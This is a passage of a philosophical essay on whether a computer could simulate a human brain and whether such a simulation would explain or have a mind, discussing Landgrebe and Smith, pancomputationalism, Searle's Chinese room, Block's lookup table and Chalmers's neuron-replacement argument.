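4. A model learned from past data is reliable only if new data follow the same pattern, and in a non-ergodic system they don't.
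5. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and no machine will ever match it.

They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble. In each round, a fair coin decides whether your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average amount held across all players grows by 5% per round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average across all players is about 130 times the original stake, because a few players have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left.

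Whether their claim about equations holds depends on the level of detail. Physicists already have the equations for atoms, but the starting state is out of reach, as Landgrebe and Smith maintain, and so is the computing power. For spiking neurons, the computing power is nearly available, but the equations are approximations and many of their parameters are unknown. The prospects for simulating a brain therefore depend on whether some intermediate level is both accurate enough and measurable. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that none is, but many neuroscientists disagree. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now see human brain emulation as a matter of when and not if, though probably a few decades away. So far, results from flies support the hopeful view better than results from worms do, and neither set comes from a mammal.

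### Networks that exist but may be impossible to find

Some defenders of artificial intelligence answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorems. George Cybenko, and Kurt Hornik with colleagues, proved the first of these in 1989. A simple neural network computes

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is a list of inputs, A and C are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a fixed function that each unit in the middle layer applies to its total. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a limited range (endpoints included) and any permitted error, some network of this form stays within that error of f.

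For example, let σ leave positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Each unit then adds one bend to a graph made of straight line segments. Ten units can join eleven points on the curve x² between 0 and 1, matching the curve to within 0.0025. With a hundred units, the largest error is 0.000025.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the argument goes, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why this does not show that anyone could build the network:

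- The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a limited amount of data will find them. Choosing them for x² was easy because we already knew the function.
- It covers only a limited range of inputs, and people keep meeting new situations. The ten-unit network continues in a straight line beyond 1, so for x = 2 it gives 2.9 instead of 4.
- It assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour is one.

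The first two points are right, and the first applies equally to the approximability thesis. The third is less convincing as an objection to simulating brains. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, but that is compatible with a fixed rule whose inputs include the current state of the brain.

### A particular brain or a typical one

Much of the difficulty comes from copying one individual. To predict what a particular person will say or preserve their memories, a simulation needs the details that differ from one brain to the next. A simulation of a typical brain needs only a combination of details that a healthy brain might have.

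Brains of the same species can differ a good deal and still work. Two worms of the same age may differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, yet both can crawl and find food. Shiu's model used the wiring of one fly, and its predictions held for others. The model would presumably miss individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, which can last for days and differ even between genetically identical flies.

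Lappalainen's results depended on correct wiring, which suggests that even a typical brain is much more than a random network with the right averages. Someone would probably have to map at least one real brain in detail and fill the gaps with values measured in others. Errors would do no harm if the result matched a different healthy brain, so nobody would need to measure 10^26 particles in one particular head. A typical brain would be as useful as a copy for asking whether a simulated brain could have a mind.

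### Systems that never repeat themselves

Non-ergodic systems can be easy to model. The rule of the coin gamble can be stated in one sentence, and a program can calculate both averages exactly. A ball that rolls off a ridge into one of two valleys and stays there is also non-ergodic, because its average position over time depends on which valley it enters. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone cannot make those systems impossible to model, and Landgrebe and Smith need to identify a further property that does.

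They also apply the argument to "all organisms and also all of inanimate nature", which they count as complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. That includes the atmosphere, which forecasters model well enough to make useful predictions several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can work for limited purposes. So the disagreement is about how good a model of a brain has to be, which is again the empirical question about detail.

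Premise 4 is correct about models that learn only from past behaviour. Simeon's networks, for example, may fail if a worm does something that none of the 284 did. A model of the mechanism is less likely to fail in this way. When a person enters an unfamiliar room, their pattern of brain activity may be entirely new, but sodium still passes through the channels in their neurons according to the same laws. The model could still fail if the new situation involved a process its builders left out.

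Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single history and could not forecast an open environment. A brain cannot forecast one either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond sensibly to events they could not have prepared for, and call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation that received the same signals from its surroundings would respond the same way, without having to predict them.

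### Intelligence without a simulated brain

Machines might still be generally intelligent even if nobody can ever simulate a brain. Today's AI systems do not simulate brains, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes their designs as fundamentally different, despite shared terms like "neurons" and "networks". Yet Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models very effective at software engineering if someone carefully reviews the output.

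Their conclusion therefore needs another premise, that a machine could have general intelligence only by reproducing the whole human system. They support this premise by pointing out that illness or drugs can badly impair thinking even when they affect only part of the brain. That is good evidence that human thinking depends on many parts of the brain working together, but it does not show that every intelligent system needs the same parts.

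They also expect machines to fail at tasks that require something absent from their training data. The AI-generated proof of blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations is evidence against this, since there was no earlier proof to learn from.

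## Why a simulation of a mind may explain little

An accurate simulation of a brain could calculate what the brain does without showing anyone how the brain does it, and its success wouldn't show that the brain itself works by calculating. This is a reason to doubt Hassabis's claim that to simulate a thing is, in some sense, to have understood it.

### Modelling a stomach and explaining a calculator

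Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, separates two uses of computation in science. In computational modelling, a computer calculates what a system does. In computational explanation, the system itself computes, and its computations explain what it can do.

A physiologist could write a program that computes how fast a stomach breaks down a meal, even though the stomach itself doesn't compute anything. A pocket calculator does compute. If someone enters 5 + 7, the display shows 12 because the circuits turn the two numbers into patterns of high and low voltage and combine them by the rules of binary addition. One could also model the calculator the way one models the stomach, by following the charge through its circuits. That model would predict the right display without any reference to addition.

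Scientists need computers to study brains for the same reason they need them to study rivers. As Piccinini points out, most systems of equations have no formula that gives the state at any later time, so a computer has to work forward step by step. This need comes from the equations, so it is no evidence that brains or rivers are computers.

Even some strong critics of computational theories of mind accept that brains can be simulated. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle thinks it is obvious that a computer could simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He derives this from the Church–Turing thesis, which does not support it, but the mistake does not affect his main point that being able to simulate the brain on a computer does not settle whether the brain is a computer.

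The approximability thesis is about modelling, and it applies to stomachs as well as brains. It therefore cannot explain how thinking differs from digestion, and the prospect of such an explanation is what made computational theories of mind attractive.

Neuroscientists do offer more specific explanations. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond gives the example that the brain locates a sound by computing the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. A sound from the far left reaches the right ear about 0.6 milliseconds after it reaches the left. The explanation predicts that if headphones play a click slightly later in the right ear, the click will seem to come from the left, and it does. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argues that computational models with this sort of empirical support are becoming more common, and that they explain by describing mechanisms. If so, the support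 for computationalism comes from experiments on brains, not from the approximability thesis.

### Does everything compute?

Pancomputationalism, the view that everything is a computer, comes in weak and strong forms. In the weak form, usually called limited pancomputationalism, every physical system performs at least some computations, and the system's objective properties determine which ones. In the strong, or unlimited, form, every sufficiently complex system performs just about every computation. The Brains Blog's *Does Every Physical System Compute?* gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall running Microsoft Word.

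In another version, from physics, the universe is a computer at its most fundamental level, perhaps a vast grid of cells like the one in the Game of Life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no direct evidence for such a grid.

The limited form follows from a natural definition, on which a system computes a function if, whatever input state someone put it in, it would reliably end up in the matching output state. Campbell and Yang apply this definition to the planets in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* The input is the positions, speeds and masses of all the bodies at one time, and the output is their state at a later time. If someone had arranged the planets differently, they would still have moved as the laws of motion require. So, by this definition, the solar system computes the laws of motion.

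Copeland tried to avoid this result by requiring a computer to have an architecture and an algorithm as well. For example, one algorithm for planetary motion shifts the bits in a register one place to the right, which the solar system can't do because it has no registers. Campbell and Yang argue that the solar system still counts as a computer under his definition, but they don't see this as a problem. They think "compute" is a technical term in a theory of mind and need not match the everyday sense in which laptops compute and puddles don't.

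Limited pancomputationalism still allows computational explanations of minds. Its defenders explain minds by the difference between the computations a brain performs and those a rock performs. But merely saying that the brain computes explains nothing, since on this view the rock computes too. Defenders also have to say which of a brain's many computational descriptions matters. A model can divide the brain into larger or smaller pieces and use longer or shorter time steps, and it is odd to suppose that the brain performs all of the resulting computations at once.

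### The rock and the wall

If unlimited pancomputationalism were true, every rock would run the same programs as a brain, so those programs could not explain why brains think and rocks don't. Richmond adds that scientists could no longer choose between rival theories of colour vision, because the brain would be performing the computations that every one of them describes.

Hilary Putnam, who had earlier used Turing machines to defend functionalism, argued for a version of this conclusion in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument in detail. The example involves a rock, watched from 12:00 to 12:07, and a simple finite automaton (a machine with fixed memory and no tape) that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B.

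1. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven one-minute stretches, and call the sets of states that the rock passes through in them s1 to s7.
3. Let "a" mean being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let "b" mean being in s2, s4 or s6.
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

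The same trick works for any automaton without inputs, because one can always group the rock's states afterwards to fit it. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure.

Putnam and Searle both argued against computational theories of mind. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds; otherwise, a mind requires something besides the program.

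### Other inputs and separate parts

Chalmers replies that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence. To implement an automaton, a system must have states that cause one another in the way the automaton's rules require, for all inputs and not only for one run. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered some state in neither list. If the automaton also has states C and D, which it doesn't visit on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them in Putnam's construction.

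Chalmers then shows that a rock can meet both demands fairly easily. Suppose it contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. A mark scratched on the rock could serve as the dial. Suppose the automaton's rules are A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. When the dial is at 1, we let successive clock readings stand for A, B, A, B and so on, and when it is at 2, we let them stand for C, D, A, B and so on. The dial is in fact at 1, but if it had been at 2, the rock would have gone through C and D in the right order, so every rule has a reliable counterpart in the rock.

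So the reply needs more than reliable transitions. Requiring the right response to inputs helps, because an implementation must then respond correctly to every possible sequence of them, and a wall does not respond to typing as WordStar does. But many different automata can give the same outputs for the same inputs, including some that look up every answer in a table, so Chalmers also requires separate parts. If a program describes a network of 1,000 on-or-off neurons, anything that implements it must have 1,000 distinct parts, and each part must respond to the others as the wiring dictates, from any of the network's 2^1000 overall states. We have no reason to think that a rock meets this condition.

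Bishop objects in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that a computer goes through only one sequence of states on any run, and that an ordinary physical system can match that sequence for as long as the run lasts. This may matter to whether a particular run could be conscious. It matters less to explanation, because explaining someone's ability to add means covering the sums they could have done as well as the one they did.

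Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, also require that a physical state carry exactly as much information about the progress of the computation as the computational state it stands for. This condition is meant to exclude even limited pancomputationalism. Imagine a rock that warms by one degree an hour, and let its successive temperatures stand for 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails the condition because its temperature shows whether a 0 is the first or the second, which is more information than the symbol 0 carries. In a chip, any voltage within a certain range counts as 0, and the exact voltage doesn't show which 0 it is. The rock with the clock also fails, because the clock reading shows how many steps have passed.

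None of this answers Searle's deeper objection. He expected that a better definition could keep walls from running WordStar, but he also held that a physical state counts as a symbol only if somebody treats it as one. Hearts pump blood whether or not anyone thinks of them as pumps, but in his view nothing is a 0 or a 1 by nature. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high gives this view some support, because it computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if high voltage means 0. Shagrir argues that existing accounts of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once.

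Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, argues that engineers treat what a device computes as a matter of fact. For instance, they look for errors, and a calculator that shows 13 for 5 + 7 has made an error only if there is something it was supposed to compute. For Piccinini, a computing mechanism is one whose function is to produce strings of symbols from other strings by a general rule. The solar system doesn't qualify because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because it has a different one. Campbell and Yang object that this account requires an objective theory of what natural things are for, which philosophers have found very hard to provide.

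Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, sides with Searle but draws a milder conclusion. He says that describing a desktop computer as running a program is a convention, but a very useful one, because it helps people predict what the machine will do. Describing a stone that way is also permissible, but nearly useless. He points out, against Chalmers, that a person can work through a Turing machine's steps on paper, although no line on the page causes the next. This isn't a very strong counterexample, because the person and the paper together are causally organised in the right way. The person would have written something else if the starting tape had been different.

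Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, compares computation to counting. The same pile of cardboard is fifty-two cards or one deck, yet nobody thinks this makes numbers trivial, because the question we ask determines which count is relevant. Anderson and Piccinini reply that each count records something real about the pile, while Putnam's groupings record nothing about how the rock works. Their reply seems right about rocks, but the comparison is still helpful for brains. Several computational descriptions of a brain might each capture something real, and a scientist's question could determine which one is worth giving.

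### Eliasmith's argument about speed

Chris Eliasmith, who builds models of brains, objects to functionalism on different grounds. Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, attacks an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Systems with minds are computational systems.
2. Turing machines can completely describe any computational system.
3. A Turing machine's description leaves out what the machine is made of.
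4. So one can completely describe a system with a mind without mentioning what it is made of.

Eliasmith thinks "computational system" changes meaning between the first two premises. In premise 1, it means a physical thing that computes, such as a brain. Premise 2 is true only if it means an abstract set of computations. A Turing machine's table can fully describe an algorithm for addition, but it leaves out much about any device that adds, including how long the device takes.

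A functionalist could accept this and say that the omissions don't matter, because the abstract computations include everything relevant to the mind. Eliasmith replies with an example in which two machines, Athlon Alan and Intel Alan, compute the same function, which classifies an approaching object as friend or foe. Athlon Alan answers in less than a second, but Intel Alan takes nearly ten minutes. If the object is a foe, Intel Alan may not survive long enough to answer. The two are equivalent as Turing machines, but only Athlon Alan can recognise enemies in practice.

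Eliasmith also appeals to a theorem of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, which he takes to show that two implementations are not usefully equivalent unless they are nearly identical. The theorem does not show this. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes machine A print the string x. For any two universal machines A and B,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The constant c is the length of a program that lets A emulate B, and it is the same for every x. If the emulator is 10,000 bits long, it adds only 0.001% to the length of a billion-bit program. The theorem limits the length of programs, not the number of steps a computation takes, which is how Eliasmith defines complexity. Emulation often takes extra time, sometimes a lot, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, and the friend-or-foe example doesn't depend on any theorem.

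The example does show that a list of inputs and outputs is not enough to describe a mind. Functionalists can respond by adding timing to the description, so that the system must answer correctly within one second. Intel Alan then fails to meet the description, and any fast enough device meets it, whether made of silicon or neurons. Eliasmith himself suggests nearly the same change, attaching a time to every input and output and limiting how long a cognitive system may take. With this change, fewer materials could support a mind, but more than one still might.

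Whether a simulated brain is fast enough also depends on whether its surroundings are simulated with it. On LineShine, even the simple model of a human brain would run at least 45 times slower than a real one, too slow to control a robot that had to dodge cars. If the cars were part of the simulation, they would slow down by the same factor, and the simulated brain would have as much time to react as a real one.

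### Too easy and too hard to find

The other half of Eliasmith's argument is about finding evidence that two systems are equivalent. Suppose engineers have built the same four-state adding machine twice, once from silicon and once from water pipes, and a scientist finds both without knowing the design. If the scientist starts with the atoms, equivalence is too hard to find, because the descriptions of the two devices will be enormously complicated and won't match, and the scientist may never discover the four states they share. But equivalence is also too easy to find, because each device has countless possible descriptions, and a third machine built to a randomly chosen design probably has some description that matches one of the adders.

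The claim that equivalence is too easy to find depends on allowing any grouping of physical states, as Putnam did. The scientist can soon tell the random machine from the two adders by trying new inputs. For example, given rows of three and four marks, both adders return seven, but the random machine almost certainly doesn't. Eliasmith's claim that equivalence is hard to find is more convincing, because someone could know everything about a machine's atoms and still not notice that it adds.

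### The steam-engine governor

A system can also be easy to simulate but a poor candidate for computational explanation. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave what became the standard example, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788.

A cotton mill needs its engine to turn at a steady speed even when the steam pressure changes or workers switch off some of the looms. Watt's governor does this with a vertical spindle, which is geared to the engine and has two hinged arms that each carry a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. One could also build a device that, unlike the governor, repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and then moves it.

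Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gear ratio, l the length of the arms, g the strength of gravity and r a measure of friction. Then

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Once the arms settle, θ″ and θ′ are zero, which leaves

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

Half-metre arms on a spindle that turns once a second settle at about 60 degrees. They rise to about 66 degrees if the spindle turns 10% faster and fall to about 52 if it turns 10% slower.

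A computer can solve these equations by Euler's method, so it can simulate the governor. But no part of the governor measures or calculates in separate steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously change each other. The equations also explain why some nineteenth-century engines surged and slowed repeatedly instead of settling, a fault that an account in terms of measuring and adjusting could easily miss. With too little friction, the arms overshoot, the valve closes too far, and the engine slows too much. Van Gelder suggested that much of cognition might resemble the governor more than a program.

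Computationalists have replied that the governor does process information. The philosopher William Bechtel argued that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, since the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. That may be true, but on Piccinini's view it would not make the governor a computer, because things can represent without computing, as paintings do. A better reply is that the governor has an unusually easy task, since it responds only to the speed of the engine it is attached to. Someone planning tomorrow's journey or remembering a phone number has to keep track of things that are not affecting them at the moment, and computation is a more natural explanation of how they do it. Both kinds of explanation can also apply to the same machine, as when a laptop adds numbers using voltages that obey differential equations.

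### What the governor's equation leaves out

The governor also illustrates what people want from a model. A simulation that tracked every atom in the governor would predict the same angles as the equation for the settled arms, but the equation is one line long and covers every governor of this design, including those nobody has built. It shows what a change would do. Doubling the length of the arms in the example, for instance, would raise them from 60 degrees to about 76. The mass of the balls does not appear in the equation, so heavy and light balls settle at the same angle if we ignore the pull of the valve. The simulation includes the mass of every atom, and we would learn that the angle doesn't depend on mass only by running it again with heavier balls.

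A useful model compresses what it describes, predicts new cases, shows what would happen if something changed, and separates the details that matter from those that don't. An accurate simulation of a brain would do well at predicting new cases and showing the effects of changes, unlike a stored record of one brain's voltages. But a simulation with a separate strength for each of 10^15 synapses compresses very little, and it does not by itself show which synapses matter. If the simulated person forgot a name, the program could print every voltage in the brain at that moment. The printout would fully describe what happened, but nearly everyone who read it would still not know why the person forgot.

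Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, argues that computational models explain to the extent that they describe the mechanism responsible, and that accurate prediction alone is not enough. Richmond quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, as saying that predicting a rabbit will come out of the hat is not the same as understanding the trick. By Kaplan's standard, a simulation modeled on real neurons and their connections explains more than a network that learned to imitate recordings. But such a simulation may describe so much of the mechanism that nobody can find the part they were asking about.

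Richmond thinks a computational model can explain a mental ability even if the brain is not a computer. Scientists have used the equations of fluid flow to model traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid. Similarly, ideas from computer science can help neuroscientists describe how causes are organised in the brain, and the model succeeds if the description is right. If Richmond is correct, the dispute about rocks and walls matters less to neuroscience than philosophers have assumed, though it still matters to anyone who thinks that running a program is what makes something a mind.

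### Three games on a microprocessor

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what neuroscientists might learn from a perfect simulation. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I, and treated the chip as if it were a brain. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and the state of each one at every moment. For behaviour, they had it run the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

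They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time. In nearly half of the cases this made no difference, and in nearly half it stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred transistors affected some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors do general jobs, such as part of an addition, that are indispensable to only one of the games. A researcher who found the same pattern in an animal might wrongly conclude that the damaged part was specialised for one behaviour.

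Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although their function is not to control brightness. A statistical analysis of the whole chip did detect its clock signal. But none of the results revealed that the chip is organised into registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that decode instructions. Jonas and Kording could tell what the analyses had missed because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked.

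The test has limits. Brains keep working when they lose a few neurons, whereas a chip often fails if it loses one transistor, so damaging a brain may reveal more than damaging a chip. The three games were also too complicated to be good test behaviours. If the chip had run one program that only added numbers and another that only copied them, disabling transistors might well have revealed the adding circuit. The study therefore shows that complete data and an exact simulation are not enough without good questions, but not that the methods of neuroscience fail on brains. It also supports Eliasmith's point that the right computational description can be hard to find even when one certainly exists.

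### Experiments on a simulated brain

Jonas and Kording could run their experiments only because they had a simulation. Nobody could disable each transistor of a real chip in turn, repair it, and start again from exactly the same state. Living brains are much harder to work with, because a neuroscientist cannot remove one synapse from a person's brain and put it back, or reset the brain before repeating a question.

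All of this would be easy in a simulated brain, even one that nobody understood. A researcher could save its state, ask it a question, restore the state, weaken one group of synapses and ask again. If the program used the same random bits both times, any difference in the answer would be due to the weakened synapses. The simulation alone wouldn't show which details matter, but researchers could find out by simplifying the model step by step, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. Meteorologists already do something similar when they flatten a mountain range in a climate model to find out how the mountains affect rainfall.

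The number of possible experiments is a serious obstacle. If LineShine took 45 seconds to simulate each one-second trial, silencing each of the brain's 86 billion neurons once would take about 120,000 years, and testing every pair would add more than 10^21 trials. Researchers would need theories about which changes were worth making, and those theories would probably come from psychology and from experiments on real brains. They would also need to know whether the simulated brain could suffer, because some of the most informative experiments would not be allowed on a person.

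## Whether a simulated brain would have a mind

If the approximability thesis is true, a program could compute a brain's successive states as accurately as anyone likes. Concluding that the computer running this program would have a mind also requires the premise that anything that reproduces a brain's states closely enough has the brain's mental properties. This premise is easier to defend for intelligent behaviour than for understanding or conscious experience.

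### Intelligence, understanding and experience

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines intelligence roughly as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. If engineers connected an accurate and fast enough simulation of a brain to a robot with cameras and microphones, it would plan journeys and solve crosswords about as well as the original person, and anything that fills in the right answers has solved the crossword. Seth doubts that an ordinary computer could be conscious, but accepts that an accurate enough simulation may really be intelligent. He leaves open whether some biological forms of intelligence could not be simulated. In principle, that could happen only if the approximability thesis failed for brains.

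Understanding seems to require more than giving the right answers. Someone who reads a story in a language they know grasps what the words refer to, but someone who copies answers about the story from a crib sheet may not. Conscious experience is different from understanding. Seth uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, by which a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats probably meet this definition and stones probably don't.

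### Searle's room

The best-known argument that a program cannot produce understanding comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with rules in English for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, based only on their shapes. People outside pass in a Chinese story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, then ask in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger. Searle follows the rules and hands out symbols that mean "no". With good enough rules, his answers would match a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese. A computer running a program with the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

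Many of Searle's critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process the person carries out can understand it either. The same assumption about abilities is false. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand, with the moves written as strings of digits, could beat a grandmaster without knowing that the digits had anything to do with chess. Searle would say that playing well is not understanding, so the example doesn't refute him, but it shows that his inference needs more support.

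Searle also considered a program that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker. In this version, the man opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. But intuitions about a process this large are hard to trust. Even the simplest model of a human brain needs about 10^18 operations for each second of activity, so a person doing one operation a second would take about 30 billion years to simulate one second.

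### Storms and calculators

In the same paper, Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asked why anyone would expect simulated understanding to be real understanding. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply with the example of software that simulates a desktop calculator, including its logic gates. If someone types in 2 + 2, the simulated calculator shows 4, and it has really added the numbers. Digital money is also real money, even though a simulated curry can't feed anyone.

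A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, because the simulation keeps the mathematical relations between the storm's states but contains no water. Simulated addition is still addition, because addition consists of such relations. A simulated brain would therefore have a mind if having a mind is like adding, but not if it is like being wet. The examples don't show which it is like. Seth similarly says that a simulation is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness.

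Some people reply to Searle that simulated rain does make the simulated people standing in it wet. Seth objects that the rain would feel wet to them only if they could feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

### At which level is consciousness fixed?

Chandaria and colleagues propose treating the dispute as one about levels of description. Physicists can describe a gas by the position and speed of every molecule, or more coarsely by its temperature and pressure. The coarse description groups together all arrangements of molecules that have the same temperature and pressure. People can also describe brains and computers in finer or coarser detail. A level of description fixes a property if any two systems that match at that level also match in that property. The critical level for consciousness is the coarsest level that fixes it.

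Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels, from coarse to fine:

| Level | What two systems must share | A view on which this level is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Their outputs for every possible input | Analytic behaviourism |
| Computation | The algorithms that turn inputs into outputs | Computational functionalism |
| Intrinsic causal structure | The pattern of physical causes and effects among their parts | Integrated information theory |
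| Organism | The functions that keep a living body going | Seth's biological naturalism |
| Organism and environment | The body's continuing interaction with its surroundings | Enactivism |

A program that runs the right algorithms preserves whatever the first two levels determine, but it may lose whatever depends on the other three. Chandaria and colleagues admit that a single critical level is an idealisation, since some theories set conditions at several levels or on the relations between them.

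The choice of level can matter more than the evidence about a particular system. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their method to today's language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and which levels they favoured. They give these figures to show how much the estimate depends on such assumptions, and do not claim that the true probability lies in this range.

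### Block's lookup table

One can test the behavioural level by imagining a machine that behaves like a person but works in a completely different way, such as the one Ned Block described in 1981. Programmers list every possible conversation that lasts up to an hour, and keep the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The list would be finite but impossibly long. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

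The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block (1981), *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, says that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He doesn't require that processing to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose psychology works very differently, and he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

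Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. Seth uses it only for what a system can do, and in that sense the machine is quite intelligent for an hour, so part of the disagreement is about the word. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's lack of intelligence comes from its linguistic behaviour and not from its inner workings. Its conversation does have limits. For example, it can't comment on events since the programmers made the list unless the judge mentions them. But a person who had spent that time in a windowless cell would have the same limitation and could still think.

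Block's machine matches only a person's behaviour, while the premise about simulated brains is about matching the brain's states. But a lookup table can also list internal states, such as the voltage of every neuron at every moment. A machine using this table would accurately describe a brain's successive states, as a simulation must, but only by looking them up. Anyone who accepts Block's verdict on the first machine should presumably accept it for this one too. If so, accurate descriptions are not enough for a mind, and a defender of the premise should also require that the machine's states cause one another as the brain's states do.

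### Replacing neurons with chips

David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this causal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the parts are made of. His argument uses a thought experiment that other philosophers had discussed since at least 1980:

1. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
2. The surgeon continues until the whole brain consists of chips. They affect one another just as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
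3. Suppose the silicon brain has no conscious experience. Then the person's experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded away during the operation.
4. If it stopped suddenly, a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between a rich conscious life and none at all, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, there was a stage when the person saw only a dull pink where they used to see bright red, but sincerely insisted that the red was as bright as ever. It is hard to believe that someone who was thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience.
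6. So the silicon brain probably has the same experiences as the original.

According to Seth, Block objects that this argument begs the question. Anyone who thinks experience depends on living tissue will expect it to fade as chips replace the tissue. The chips are designed to keep the person talking in the same way whatever happens to their experience, so the person's insistence that nothing has changed is not evidence that their experience is the same. Seth adds that people's experience can change without their noticing.

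This is the most damaging objection, because step 5 is the step an opponent has most reason to reject. But anyone who rejects it has to accept that a clear-headed person's sincere reports about their experiences could be completely wrong, and scientists who study consciousness rely heavily on such reports. Chalmers claimed only that such error is implausible, and on that point the argument still has some force.

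Other critics doubt that the surgeon could carry out step 1. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. To replace a neuron exactly, a chip would have to detect the gas at an enormous number of places. Some of a neuron's spikes also seem to protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so its signalling is hard to separate from its metabolism. These problems are serious for surgery but matter less for a complete simulation, because a program can calculate how the gas spreads and how the chemicals build up.

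The silicon brain's 86 billion chips physically act on one another, whereas a simulated brain usually runs on processors that read numbers from memory, update them and write them back. Chalmers extended his argument to cover this difference in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagined tiny demons doing the neurons' work, then merged neighbouring demons until only one was left, which kept a record of every neuron's state on slips of paper. The result is much like Searle's room. The merging changes how the brain's parts physically affect one another without changing the brain's behaviour. Someone could therefore accept that the silicon brain is conscious and still deny that the simulation is.

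### Living processes

Functionalists can accept both of Chalmers's steps, from neurons to chips and from chips to a single processor. On their view, a simulation has to preserve the brain's causal organisation, the way its states respond to inputs and to one another, to have a mind. Block's table lacks this organisation, so functionalists can agree with him about it.

Biological naturalists think that a simulated brain would lack something essential to a mind. Searle coined the name for his view that brains cause consciousness through their particular biology. Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

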